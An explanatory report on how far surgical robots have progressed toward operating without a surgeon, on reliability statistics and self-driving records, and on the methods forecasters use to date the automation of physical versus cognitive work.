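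### Levels of surgical autonomy

Robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, but a surgeon controls their every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). Researchers use a scale from 0 to 5 to describe how much a robot does without that control. This version comes from Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*:

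| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon steers every movement |
| 1 | The surgeon steers, and the robot guides or restrains the movement |
| 2 | The surgeon starts a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out |
| 3 | The robot proposes plans, a person chooses or approves one, and the robot carries it out |
| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
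| 5 | The robot performs the whole operation without a person |

The survey's surgeon milestone requires "unaided machines", so it corresponds roughly to level 5 for every operation a surgeon performs. No system had reached that level for any operation when the 2024 review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* appeared.

Some machines already treat people with little human control. Aquablation, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, can complete an operation autonomously once people have supplied the images and the plan, according to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*. The CyberKnife robot aims radiation at brain and spine tumours under human supervision. But CyberKnife never touches the patient, and bone holds its targets in place. Saeidi and colleagues point out that a plan made before the operation doesn't work for most soft tissue, which moves with each breath and changes shape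 under the instruments.

News coverage can obscure a robot's level of autonomy. In 2026, humanoid robots took part in two gallbladder removals on live pigs. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) explains that a senior surgeon steered the operating robot from a console in both. That puts the trial at level 0, yet New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reported that in one of the operations, two humanoids "finished the operation solo". The trial is evidence about robot bodies, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software could replace the surgeon.

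### Stitching a pig's bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of intestine together. In the experiments that Saeidi's team at Johns Hopkins University published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, a surgeon first cut the bowel, hung up the two ends and put fluorescent markers on the tissue. The robot then worked like this:

1. It waited for a pause in the breathing and mapped the tissue in three dimensions.
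2. It proposed two plans for the stitches, and an operator chose one.
3. It placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
4. It took another picture. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 millimetres, it suggested making a new plan.

When a stitch went wrong, the operator adjusted the tool's position on a screen and the robot tried again. The team tested STAR on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing, and then on living pigs.

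| | Artificial bowel | Living pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Bowels STAR stitched | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches right at the first attempt | 83% of 118 | 66% of 86 |
| STAR's average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Surgeons' time | 32 minutes with a robot they steered, 51 with hand-held tools | 26 minutes (one operation) |

The pigs' bowels healed about as well as the bowel in the comparison operation. On artificial bowel, STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, which matters because uneven stitches can leak.

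Without the operator, though, the operations on pigs would probably have failed. Each pig needed about 20 stitches, and a robot that gets 66% of stitches right has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting 20 in a row right without correction. The robot was no less accurate on the first try than the surgeon in the comparison operation, who got only 57% right, but the surgeon noticed and repaired the mistakes without help.

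The drop from 83% to 66% also suggests that tests on models can overstate how well a robot will do in living animals. In the pigs, tissue swelled until it no longer fitted the tool, gas leaked around the instruments and the tool bent under load. STAR got fewer stitches right in the pigs even though it had more human help. The team had lowered the speed limits and added safety checks, such as having the operator approve each firing of the needle.

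*Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) reports an experiment in which STAR placed 94.74% of stitches accurately by itself and 98.1% when a surgeon intervened a quarter of the time. At those rates, a row of 20 stitches would have a 34% chance of containing no misplaced stitches without help and a 68% chance with it. About one row in three would therefore contain a mistake even with the surgeon's help.

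### Clipping and cutting pig gallbladders

Three years later, a team led by Axel Krieger, who had also worked on STAR, tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not been trained on (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). The robot succeeded on all eight without human intervention, though the organs had been removed from the animals.

The robot was a da Vinci machine, the kind surgeons control in hospitals. It had to complete 17 steps to put three clips on an artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each between the clips. It had learned from about 17 hours of human demonstrations. One neural network chose the next instruction in plain words, such as "grab gallbladder", and another turned it into movement.

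*SRT-H* (2025), the developers' project page, notes that every step must succeed, so the chance of failure grows with the length of the procedure. The developers therefore trained the robot to recover from mistakes by staging some, such as a missed grasp, and recording how to correct each one. The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science, so without the ability to recover it might not have completed any of the eight procedures. In one case it was about to clip both tubes together, and the first network redirected it to one.

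That correction came before the clip closed. In all the recoveries the developers show, the robot has missed or aimed badly but has not yet damaged anything. The developers don't show what the robot would do after cutting the wrong tube.

The trial was easier than a real operation in other ways. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would, and that there was no breathing or real bleeding. The robot did cope when the team used red dye as a substitute for blood, although it had not trained with the dye. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot was about 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that his team ran it slowly so that someone could step in.

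### Living rabbits in 2026

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that removed the appendix from three of four living rabbits. The team fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four other rabbits and trained a neural network to copy the movements. The network then controlled two robot arms, one of which cut tissue with an electric current. Several team members work at Rosota, a company in Seoul.

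A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation had been reached. The robot then took between 15 and 34 seconds. It was in control for just over a minute in total across the three successful operations.

In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before it touched anything. The surgeon finished the operation by hand, and all four animals survived the week of observation. Yee and colleagues count this as a fault in the controller, not in what the network had learned. That distinction helps engineers find the problem, but a robot working without a surgeon would still have left the operation unfinished.

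The surgeon had to supply the phase because the robot had learned the movements of the operation much better than it had learned to follow the operation's progress. Its own estimate of the phase, based on the camera, agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In the team's simulator, the robot reached the tissue and closed its jaws on it safely in 81% of attempts when it was given the correct phase, compared with 25% when it relied on an estimate.

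Yee's team also found that a common way of choosing between robot models, comparing how closely they predict the movements in recordings, can favour the more dangerous one. As the team retrained more of the network's vision system, the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulator attempts in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 attempts, but a rise that large is unlikely to be chance.

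No comparable robot appears to have operated by itself on the soft tissue of a living person. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes surgery as still manual, with only selected subtasks automated in research.

### How many successes would be enough

Eight successes out of eight sounds like complete reliability, but a mediocre robot could manage it with some luck. A robot that succeeds 69% of the time has a 5% chance of eight successes in a row, because 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. The same formula gives the lowest success rate that a longer unbroken run would leave plausible:

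| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

For three successes out of four, as in the rabbits, the usual 95% range runs from 19% to 99%.

The survey's milestone is a machine that is better than human surgeons, so a test must include enough operations to detect serious injuries that surgeons rarely cause. If surgeons cause a serious injury in one operation out of 300, a robot would need to complete about 900 operations without a serious injury before anyone could be confident that it was at least as safe. If it caused even one, the test would need to include more operations.

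The gallbladder robot's true success rate could be 99.9%, but eight trials are too few to show it. Progress from a first success to a reliable machine can therefore be slow and hard for forecasters to see from outside.

### Which parts of a surgeon's job the experiments cover

| Part of the job | STAR, pigs | SRT-H, pig organs | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and the decision to operate | People | People | People |
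| Opening the body and placing instruments | Surgeon | None, as the organs were outside the body | Surgeon |
| Planning | Robot proposed, operator approved | Robot chose each step | Surgeon set each phase |
| Cutting, clipping or stitching | Robot stitched, operator corrected | Robot | Robot, in three of four |
| Serious bleeding | No test | Red dye only | No test |
| Responsibility for the patient | People | People | Surgeon |

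The evidence is strongest for cutting, clipping and stitching, but even in those tasks each robot did one short part of one operation. The pig operations with STAR lasted about four hours in total, and the robot's stitching took about one hour of that.

Experiments in robotic tumour removal tend to leave out what makes the surgery difficult. A surgeon has to find the edge of the tumour and cut far enough outside it to remove all the cancer, without taking more of the organ than necessary. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* lists earlier robots that handled only part of this problem. One peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad, with no margin to judge. Another cut a margin on a pig's tongue, but around a tumour that was only a flat shape. A third cleared blocked airways, where leaving some tumour behind is acceptable.

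Responsibility is harder to classify. A patient's wish for a person to blame might be one of the human advantages that the survey leaves out. But taking responsibility also involves skills that a machine would need to do the job unaided, such as noticing that an operation is going badly and deciding to stop or change the plan.

### What surgeons expect

Medical writers on autonomous surgery tend to be cautious and avoid naming years. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 article, predicts that fully autonomous systems will take a long time, "even beyond our estimates", mainly because anatomy varies and moves. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review of chest surgery, predicts that breathing and the closeness of major blood vessels will delay autonomy there.

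Krieger, an engineer, is more hopeful about the near future. In 2025 he expected robots to take over suction and holding tissue within a few years, but he expected it to be "a while" before they took over whole procedures such as gallbladder removal. He also said that a surgeon should always supervise.

These views are consistent with the late date AI researchers forecast for the surgeon's job, which was later in 2023 than in 2016, but they do not independently confirm it. Krieger was describing clinical and commercial use, while the survey question was about when a machine could do the job. A robot that always works under supervision would never meet the survey's definition, however good it became. Comparing the two directly would require asking surgeons the survey's question.

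*Hey Siri!* compares surgery with driving. The instrument is the car, surgical technique is how it is driven, and anatomy is the road and everything on and around it. On this analogy, a surgical robot faces a new road in every patient. Cars, by contrast, have maps and a much longer record.

### Self-driving forecasts and their record

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Four of the questions were meant to test how well respondents could forecast. In two of these, respondents estimated the probability that Level 4 cars would be available by the end of 2019 and that Level 5 cars would be available by the end of 2021. A Level 4 car drives without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere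 a person could.

Nobody had a Level 5 car by the end of 2021, so a good forecaster should have given that question a low probability. The Level 4 question is harder to grade because the answer depends on what "available" means. In 2019 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving some passengers rides near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but it didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020.

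Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not publish the answers to either question, so we cannot tell whether AI researchers were too optimistic about cars. They reported that 41 of 157 experts answered 0% or 100% to at least one of the four test questions. Complete certainty about events up to three years away is rarely justified, and it is a reason to doubt forecasts that look decades ahead.

In the same survey, experts seemed to expect the last part of automation to be slow. Their median estimates gave AI systems an even chance of being able to do half of the tasks people are paid for within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. They thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as all the progress before it. These figures are shares of different tasks, not success rates at one task, but driving has followed a similar pattern, with systems handling ordinary traffic long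 before rare situations.

Some company dates were far too early. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Neither happened on time. AI researchers were more cautious, but their date for automating truck driving also moved later, from 11 years away in 2016 to about 12 years away in 2023.

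Driverless cars eventually arrived in some cities. In 2025 Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes are common enough for a record of that length to be informative, although Waymo makes the comparison itself and chooses where its cars drive.

Road deaths are much rarer than injuries, at roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the calculation used for surgical robots, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as that average. A 20-mile demonstration drive provides almost no evidence about the rate of either injuries or deaths.

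An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a system that handles ordinary situations can fail in a rare one. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over for safety, as it would after a minor collision, but dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

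Driverless cars also get help from people. When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote employee, who doesn't steer. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. This is sensible for a taxi service, because a car can often stop and wait for an answer. But the survey's definition of an automated occupation requires machines to work unaided, so a truck that sometimes needs remote advice would not strictly satisfy it. A trucker's job also includes inspecting the vehicle, securing the load and dealing with breakdowns.

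### Hardware cost and wear

An occupation counts as automated only if machines are also cheaper than people, so the price, speed and lifetime of the hardware matter. New Atlas reports that a conventional surgical robot weighs around 800 kilograms, compared with 27 kilograms for the humanoid used on the pigs. A surgeon who operated one of the humanoids said it cost "a fraction" as much. However, the humanoids needed recalibrating in the middle of a procedure, and the operations took longer than usual.

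Slow surgery also costs more. STAR took about 36 minutes longer than the surgeon in the pig comparison. If an operating theatre costs $40 a minute, that adds more than $1,400 to each operation, excluding the price of the robot. Much of the extra time went on planning, human supervision and low speed limits that protected the tissue. A faster robot would reduce this cost but might make more mistakes, so a laboratory could meet the survey's cost condition or its quality condition without meeting both.

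A short demonstration also reveals little about wear. Suppose a robot develops a mechanical fault once every 1,000 hours on average. About one 15-minute demonstration in 4,000 would have a fault, as would about one four-hour operation in 250. At the same rate, a truck driven for 2,500 hours a year would have two or three faults a year, some of them at motorway speed.

Hardware can delay a machine's use even when its software is ready. In May 2025 the company Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in the seat at the request of the manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the trucks.

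### Whether respondents counted regulation

Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to consider only feasibility, so the forecast dates should account for reliability and cost but not for the wait for official approval. If a laboratory built a robot in 2050 that was better and cheaper than surgeons, and regulators approved it in 2060, the correct answer would be 2050.

Some respondents may have added the ten years anyway. People mostly hear about self-driving cars through news of permits, bans and launches, and surgery is among the most closely regulated jobs. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 survey measured how well respondents followed the instruction.

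Regulation cannot explain the order of the occupations, though. Respondents expected truck driving to be automated first, although it is heavily regulated, and AI research last, although nobody needs a licence or a regulator's approval to automate it. Expectations about approval could at most have added some years to the forecast for surgeons.

Approval and reliability are also hard to separate in practice. Krieger plans to have his robot operate on living pigs, then to run a first study in humans and seek approval. These studies would show whether the robot works, so the time they take is partly a matter of feasibility. But regulators decide whether a study on patients may begin, and they can limit how quickly a laboratory gathers the thousands of operations it needs. Strict rules could therefore delay the development of a capable robot as well as its use.

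A survey could measure the effect by asking half of its respondents to assume that regulators will allow any trial and approve any machine that works. If that half gave a much earlier date for the surgeon than the other half did, but the same date for the AI researcher, the published forecasts would include a good deal of expected regulatory delay.

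## How forecasters treat physical tasks separately

A single date for automating surgery combines beliefs about medical judgement, robot hands and the time it takes to prove a machine safe. Forecasters have tried five ways of dealing with the physical part separately:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave physical work out | A definition or task list limited to desk work | A date or score for desk work |
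| Add a physical test | Several tests, including one for a robot | The date when one system passes them all |
| Score bottlenecks | Ratings of the skills each occupation needs | A ranking of occupations, or a probability for each |
| Extrapolate by field | Repeated measurements in one field | A growth rate, and a date if growth continues |
| Add a lag | A date for cognitive work and a delay for robots | A date for physical work |

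### Leaving physical work out

A forecaster can define a milestone so that it needs no robot. The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

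Both dates are later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in the 2024 survey, even though HLMI includes physical work and should therefore be harder to reach. The differences in panels and questions evidently affect the dates more than whether physical work is included. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it reaches 50% only after 2050.

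The word "mainly" makes the definition unclear for some occupations. A surgeon may spend more of the week on consultations and notes than on operating, so two panellists could disagree about whether the definition covers surgery.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) applied a similar restriction to tasks in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human raters and GPT-4 counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. Manual jobs had low exposure, and some, such as dishwasher and motorcycle mechanic, had no exposed tasks. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that measures of this type leave out most physical tasks by construction. A dishwasher's low score means that a language model would help little with the job, but it doesn't indicate when a robot will do it.

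Mertens and colleagues tested language models on text-based tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a model would save at least 10% of the time, and they excluded purely physical activities. This restriction is easy to forget when an occupation includes both text-based and physical tasks. The models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of their answers were good enough to use unedited. If current trends continue, the team expects success rates of 88% to 97% across its tasks by 2030. The forecast covers written work, such as a fault report, but not the repair itself. If text takes up a tenth of a repairer's week, even a 97% success rate would cover less than a tenth of the job.

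### Adding a robot test

Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". Only the second requires a robot. An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and a copy of the stronger one on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, show how much else differs:

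| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a text chat, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for human in a two-hour chat with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous sentences; reach the 75th percentile in school-leavers' mathematics | Score highly on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems |
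| Other skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
| Human standard | "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human" | "all completable by at least some humans" |
| Median date, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are four years and two months apart. The stronger question requires a robot, but it also has a harder conversation test, harder exams and a higher human standard, so the gap doesn't isolate the delay caused by needing a body. A forecaster could expect the robot to succeed in 2029 and the conversation test to be passed only in 2032, in which case the robot requirement wouldn't change the forecast date.

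Asking the stronger question both with and without the model car would better isolate the effect of the robot test. Even then, the difference between the forecasts would only measure how long people expect to wait for the robot after a system has passed every other test. If the robot succeeds in 2031 and the last of the other tests is passed in 2032, the difference is zero, however hard the robot was to build.

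The robot test has not kept the forecast date for the stronger question far in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasts also moved sharply earlier by 2025 on questions that include robotics thresholds. Anyone who thought robots would stay decades behind chatbots should have kept a late date. The median has changed little since then. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, and October 2032 in July.

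Manifold's copy of the stronger question shows a later date, in 2036, but this date is an average rather than a median, and the market is small.

It is hard to judge how close robots are to assembling the model car. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) placed furniture assembly at an early research stage. The nearest demonstration it cited was a robot that held one type of plank in position while a person put in all the screws. By September, GPT-6 Astra was controlling two real robot arms and succeeding at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of five tasks, which included assembly and towel folding (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*). Each attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. These tasks are much simpler than a model kit with hundreds of small parts, but a forecaster who relied on the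 February assessment would have missed the change.

### Scoring occupations by their bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013) started from what they thought computers could not yet do. In *The Future of Employment*, they named three "engineering bottlenecks" and measured them with nine ratings from the O*NET database:

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions |
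| Creativity | Originality, fine arts |
| Social skill | Perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from the nine ratings, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Truck drivers got 79% and surgeons less than 1%, the same order as in the AI Impacts surveys. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs, which Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do within "a decade or two".

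The famous 47% estimate depends on the 70 labels. If the researchers misjudged what machines could do, the classifier repeated their errors in hundreds of other occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. A bookkeeper who also deals with clients, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests. Using a survey of individual workers' tasks, they found that only 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk.

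Frey and Osborne's choice of bottlenecks has also proved partly wrong. They treated originality and artistic skill as barriers, but within ten years software was writing fluent prose and producing illustrations on request. Their classifier also gives a probability without a date, so "a decade or two" was a separate judgement that the nine ratings did not support.

Sartor and colleagues also use O*NET ratings but ask a different question: where could robots matter if they become as capable as their developers hope? The team drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 documents. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, 20 times per pair. Adding up an ability's ratings across the 16 capabilities gives its relatedness to robotics, R. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

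score = Σ(R × w) / Σw

The weight *w* is higher for abilities that are important in the occupation and needed at a high level. Suppose there were only two abilities, manual dexterity with an R of 9 and written comprehension with an R of 2. A job with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 respectively would score (5.4 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 7.25. An office job with the weights reversed would score 3.75.

Dexterity therefore raises an occupation's score in this study, whereas Frey and Osborne treated it as an obstacle to automation. The same rating can be used both ways because this study is about what robots might eventually do, while theirs is about what holds robots back. A reader who mistakes exposure for ease of automation will misjudge when jobs will disappear.

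Sewing machine operators and hand sewers rank second and third of 774 occupations in the exposure study, and Frey and Osborne gave hand sewers a 99% chance of being automatable. Yet cloth is one of the hardest materials for robots to handle, and neither method has an input for how it bends.

Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because the scores don't account for cost, safety rules or the current state of robots. They also describe an alternative by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff (2026), who rate whether already demonstrated robots can do each physical task. Repeating those ratings every year would show how quickly the number of tasks robots can do is growing, which a forecaster could use to estimate dates.

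### Extrapolating each field separately

A forecaster with several years of measurements can extend a trend instead of asking for opinions. The research group METR does this with time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

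METR also compared other fields. It found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecast for physical work therefore needs its own starting level and its own doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

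The table applies this to an invented robot that needs to reach an eight-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Starting from 1 minute | Starting from 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 98 days | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 196 days, as for software | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 392 days | 9.6 years | 6.0 years |

At the software rate, a tenfold error in the starting level changes the forecast date by less than two years. An error in the doubling time matters more when the target is far away.

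The best data series on robot performance so far covers only July to October 2026. Leet and colleagues gave nine general-purpose AI models control of the same pair of physical robot arms and set them six tasks, including stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. No model had extra training for the robot. Each model tried every task 20 times in each setting tested, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Attempts that completed only some of the steps earned partial credit. The best average score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days.

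That is much faster than the software trend, but the two rates measure different things. Unlike a time horizon, a score cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so if the trend continued, a model would reach that limit about eight weeks later. Even a perfect score on six table-top tasks would not show that the same model could wire a house.

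The rate is uncertain because it depends on the few models that set a record. Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.13 points. When the team resampled its data, Argon set a record in 45% of the samples, which gave a doubling time of around 53 days. The other samples gave a doubling time of around 42 days. GPT-6 Astra, one of the tested models, also graded every attempt from video, so any bias in its grading could affect the comparison between models.

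The partial scores reflect many half-finished tasks more than occasional complete successes. The better models usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Of 180 attempts at a task that involved standing bottles upright, 6 got one bottle up and none got two. The team had placed them near the limit of the arms' reach, which left few ways to grip the bottles.

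Even a long series would not settle what to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that human time may not be the best yardstick for physical intelligence. The hardest moment in physical work may be a short one that demands precision, as Rivière and Denain's assessments suggest. They judged that robots in the laboratory still had significant limits at inserting small objects such as keys, which takes a person a few seconds. They gave a better rating to sorting packages on a conveyor belt, which a humanoid robot had done for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

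Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard computer work is for AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites a test of simple computer use on which people scored about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems of the time scored just over 40%. Yet AI could search texts that would take a person days to read. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses doubt that a single unit of time can capture every kind of difficulty. Forecasters can still track AI progress in one field with a measure suited to it, but they cannot directly compare the results with AI's level in software.

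### Adding a lag for robots

Some forecasters first estimate when AI will automate cognitive work, then how much longer robots will take to automate physical work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that automate AI research and then direct the design and mass production of robots. Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a similar order in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI first directs human workers, which raises output before capable robots exist. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories.

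If the 50% year for cognitive work is 2032, lags of 3, 10 and 25 years put the 50% year for physical work at 2035, 2042 and 2057, as in the middle row below. The other rows use 2028 and 2050 for cognitive work.

| Cognitive work automated | 3-year lag | 10-year lag | 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 2038 | 2053 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2060 | 2075 |

Adding the middle date to the middle lag gives 2042, but that is not necessarily the 50% year for physical work. If the three dates are equally likely, the three lags are equally likely, and the dates and lags are independent, then all nine combinations are equally likely. Their median is 2053, eleven years later, because late dates and long lags push the combined date back. Forecasters should therefore combine whole distributions, not just their midpoints.

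The date and the lag probably affect each other. If AI masters cognitive work in 2028, it will start with the robots of 2028, which will need more improvement than those of 2050. An early cognitive date might therefore be followed by a longer lag.

The forecast date for cognitive tasks is itself uncertain. METR (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's timelines model is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow, and that there is little data on this. Experts are also broadly uncertain in general. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

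The length of the predicted lag between cognitive and physical automation can come almost entirely from an assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a model of economic growth in which computers take over a type of work once there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. In one example, cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap follows from assuming that physical work requires far more computing power to replace each hour of human labour. If robots are held back by a lack of data or good hands instead, that computing requirement is the wrong thing to estimate.

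### How far factories and trials limit the speed-up

A short lag requires AI to speed up nearly every part of robot development. Suppose that developing a capable robot would take 25 years at today's pace, and that AI could do all the design, programming and analysis instantly. The lag would shrink to 3 years only if physical steps, such as building and testing prototypes, made up no more than 12% of the original time. If they made up 40%, the lag would be 10 years. Much of the dispute is about that share and whether AI could also shorten the physical steps.

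Davidson and Hadshar think factories would limit growth less than most people expect. They estimate that with current physical technology and fully automated cognitive work, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, which is extremely fast by industrial standards. At that rate, going from a million robots to a billion would still take ten doublings, or about ten years. Growth could speed up as AI improves the designs, or slow down if mines, power stations or permits cannot keep up.

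Factory capacity matters less for most milestones in the AI Impacts surveys. Laundry folding, for example, is feasible once a single robot can do it in a laboratory. A forecaster might reasonably use a 3-year lag for such a task and a 25-year lag for the date when robots do most manual work, because the later date depends on an industry that can build robots in large numbers.

Physical trials limit how quickly developers can produce even a prototype. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that proving a new drug works can take "months or even years" of laboratory validation. Robots that work near people also need long tests. A larger fleet of robots could share the work of testing and collecting training data, but only after someone builds it.

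There is already some evidence that AI can speed up robotics work. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of employees without robotics expertise a series of tasks with a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team that could use Claude got more done and worked faster than the team that relied on the internet. A contest between two teams is weak evidence, though, and programming a robot that someone else has built avoids most of the slow physical steps.

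General-purpose models may also shorten the lag by controlling robots directly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of Astra's release, such models matched or beat specially trained robot software on many benchmarks. If improving a chatbot automatically makes it better at controlling robots, robots can improve while AI research is still being automated, and a forecasting model that treats these as two separate stages will give dates that are too late.

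Much of that success was in simulation. Leet and colleagues describe a test in which Astra outperformed all 40 published robot programs on a simulated set of 42 tasks. When the researchers who ran that test moved to real arms, they stopped after 33 attempts because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. In Leet's own experiments, Argon sometimes took so long to choose its next move that an arm overheated while holding its position. Anthropic found in 2026 that putting a language model in charge of a trained robot program made the program slightly worse at tasks it could already do, though the strongest models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

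Grid Robotics likewise lists short reaction times, mechanical limits and irreversible consequences as obstacles. Smarter models can plan around some of these, but computing an answer faster does not make a robot's motors stronger. The lag is therefore likely to vary by task. It could be close to zero for slow work with light, sturdy objects and much longer for surgery.

LEAP's forecasts for driverless cars concern use rather than feasibility, which adds a further delay because wide use comes later. Superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he expected a lower share of American ride-hailing trips to be driverless by 2027 than the average expert did, and that 7% would be "a lot". He compared AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Deployment is slow because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.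 He still expects driverless cars to take over almost completely eventually.
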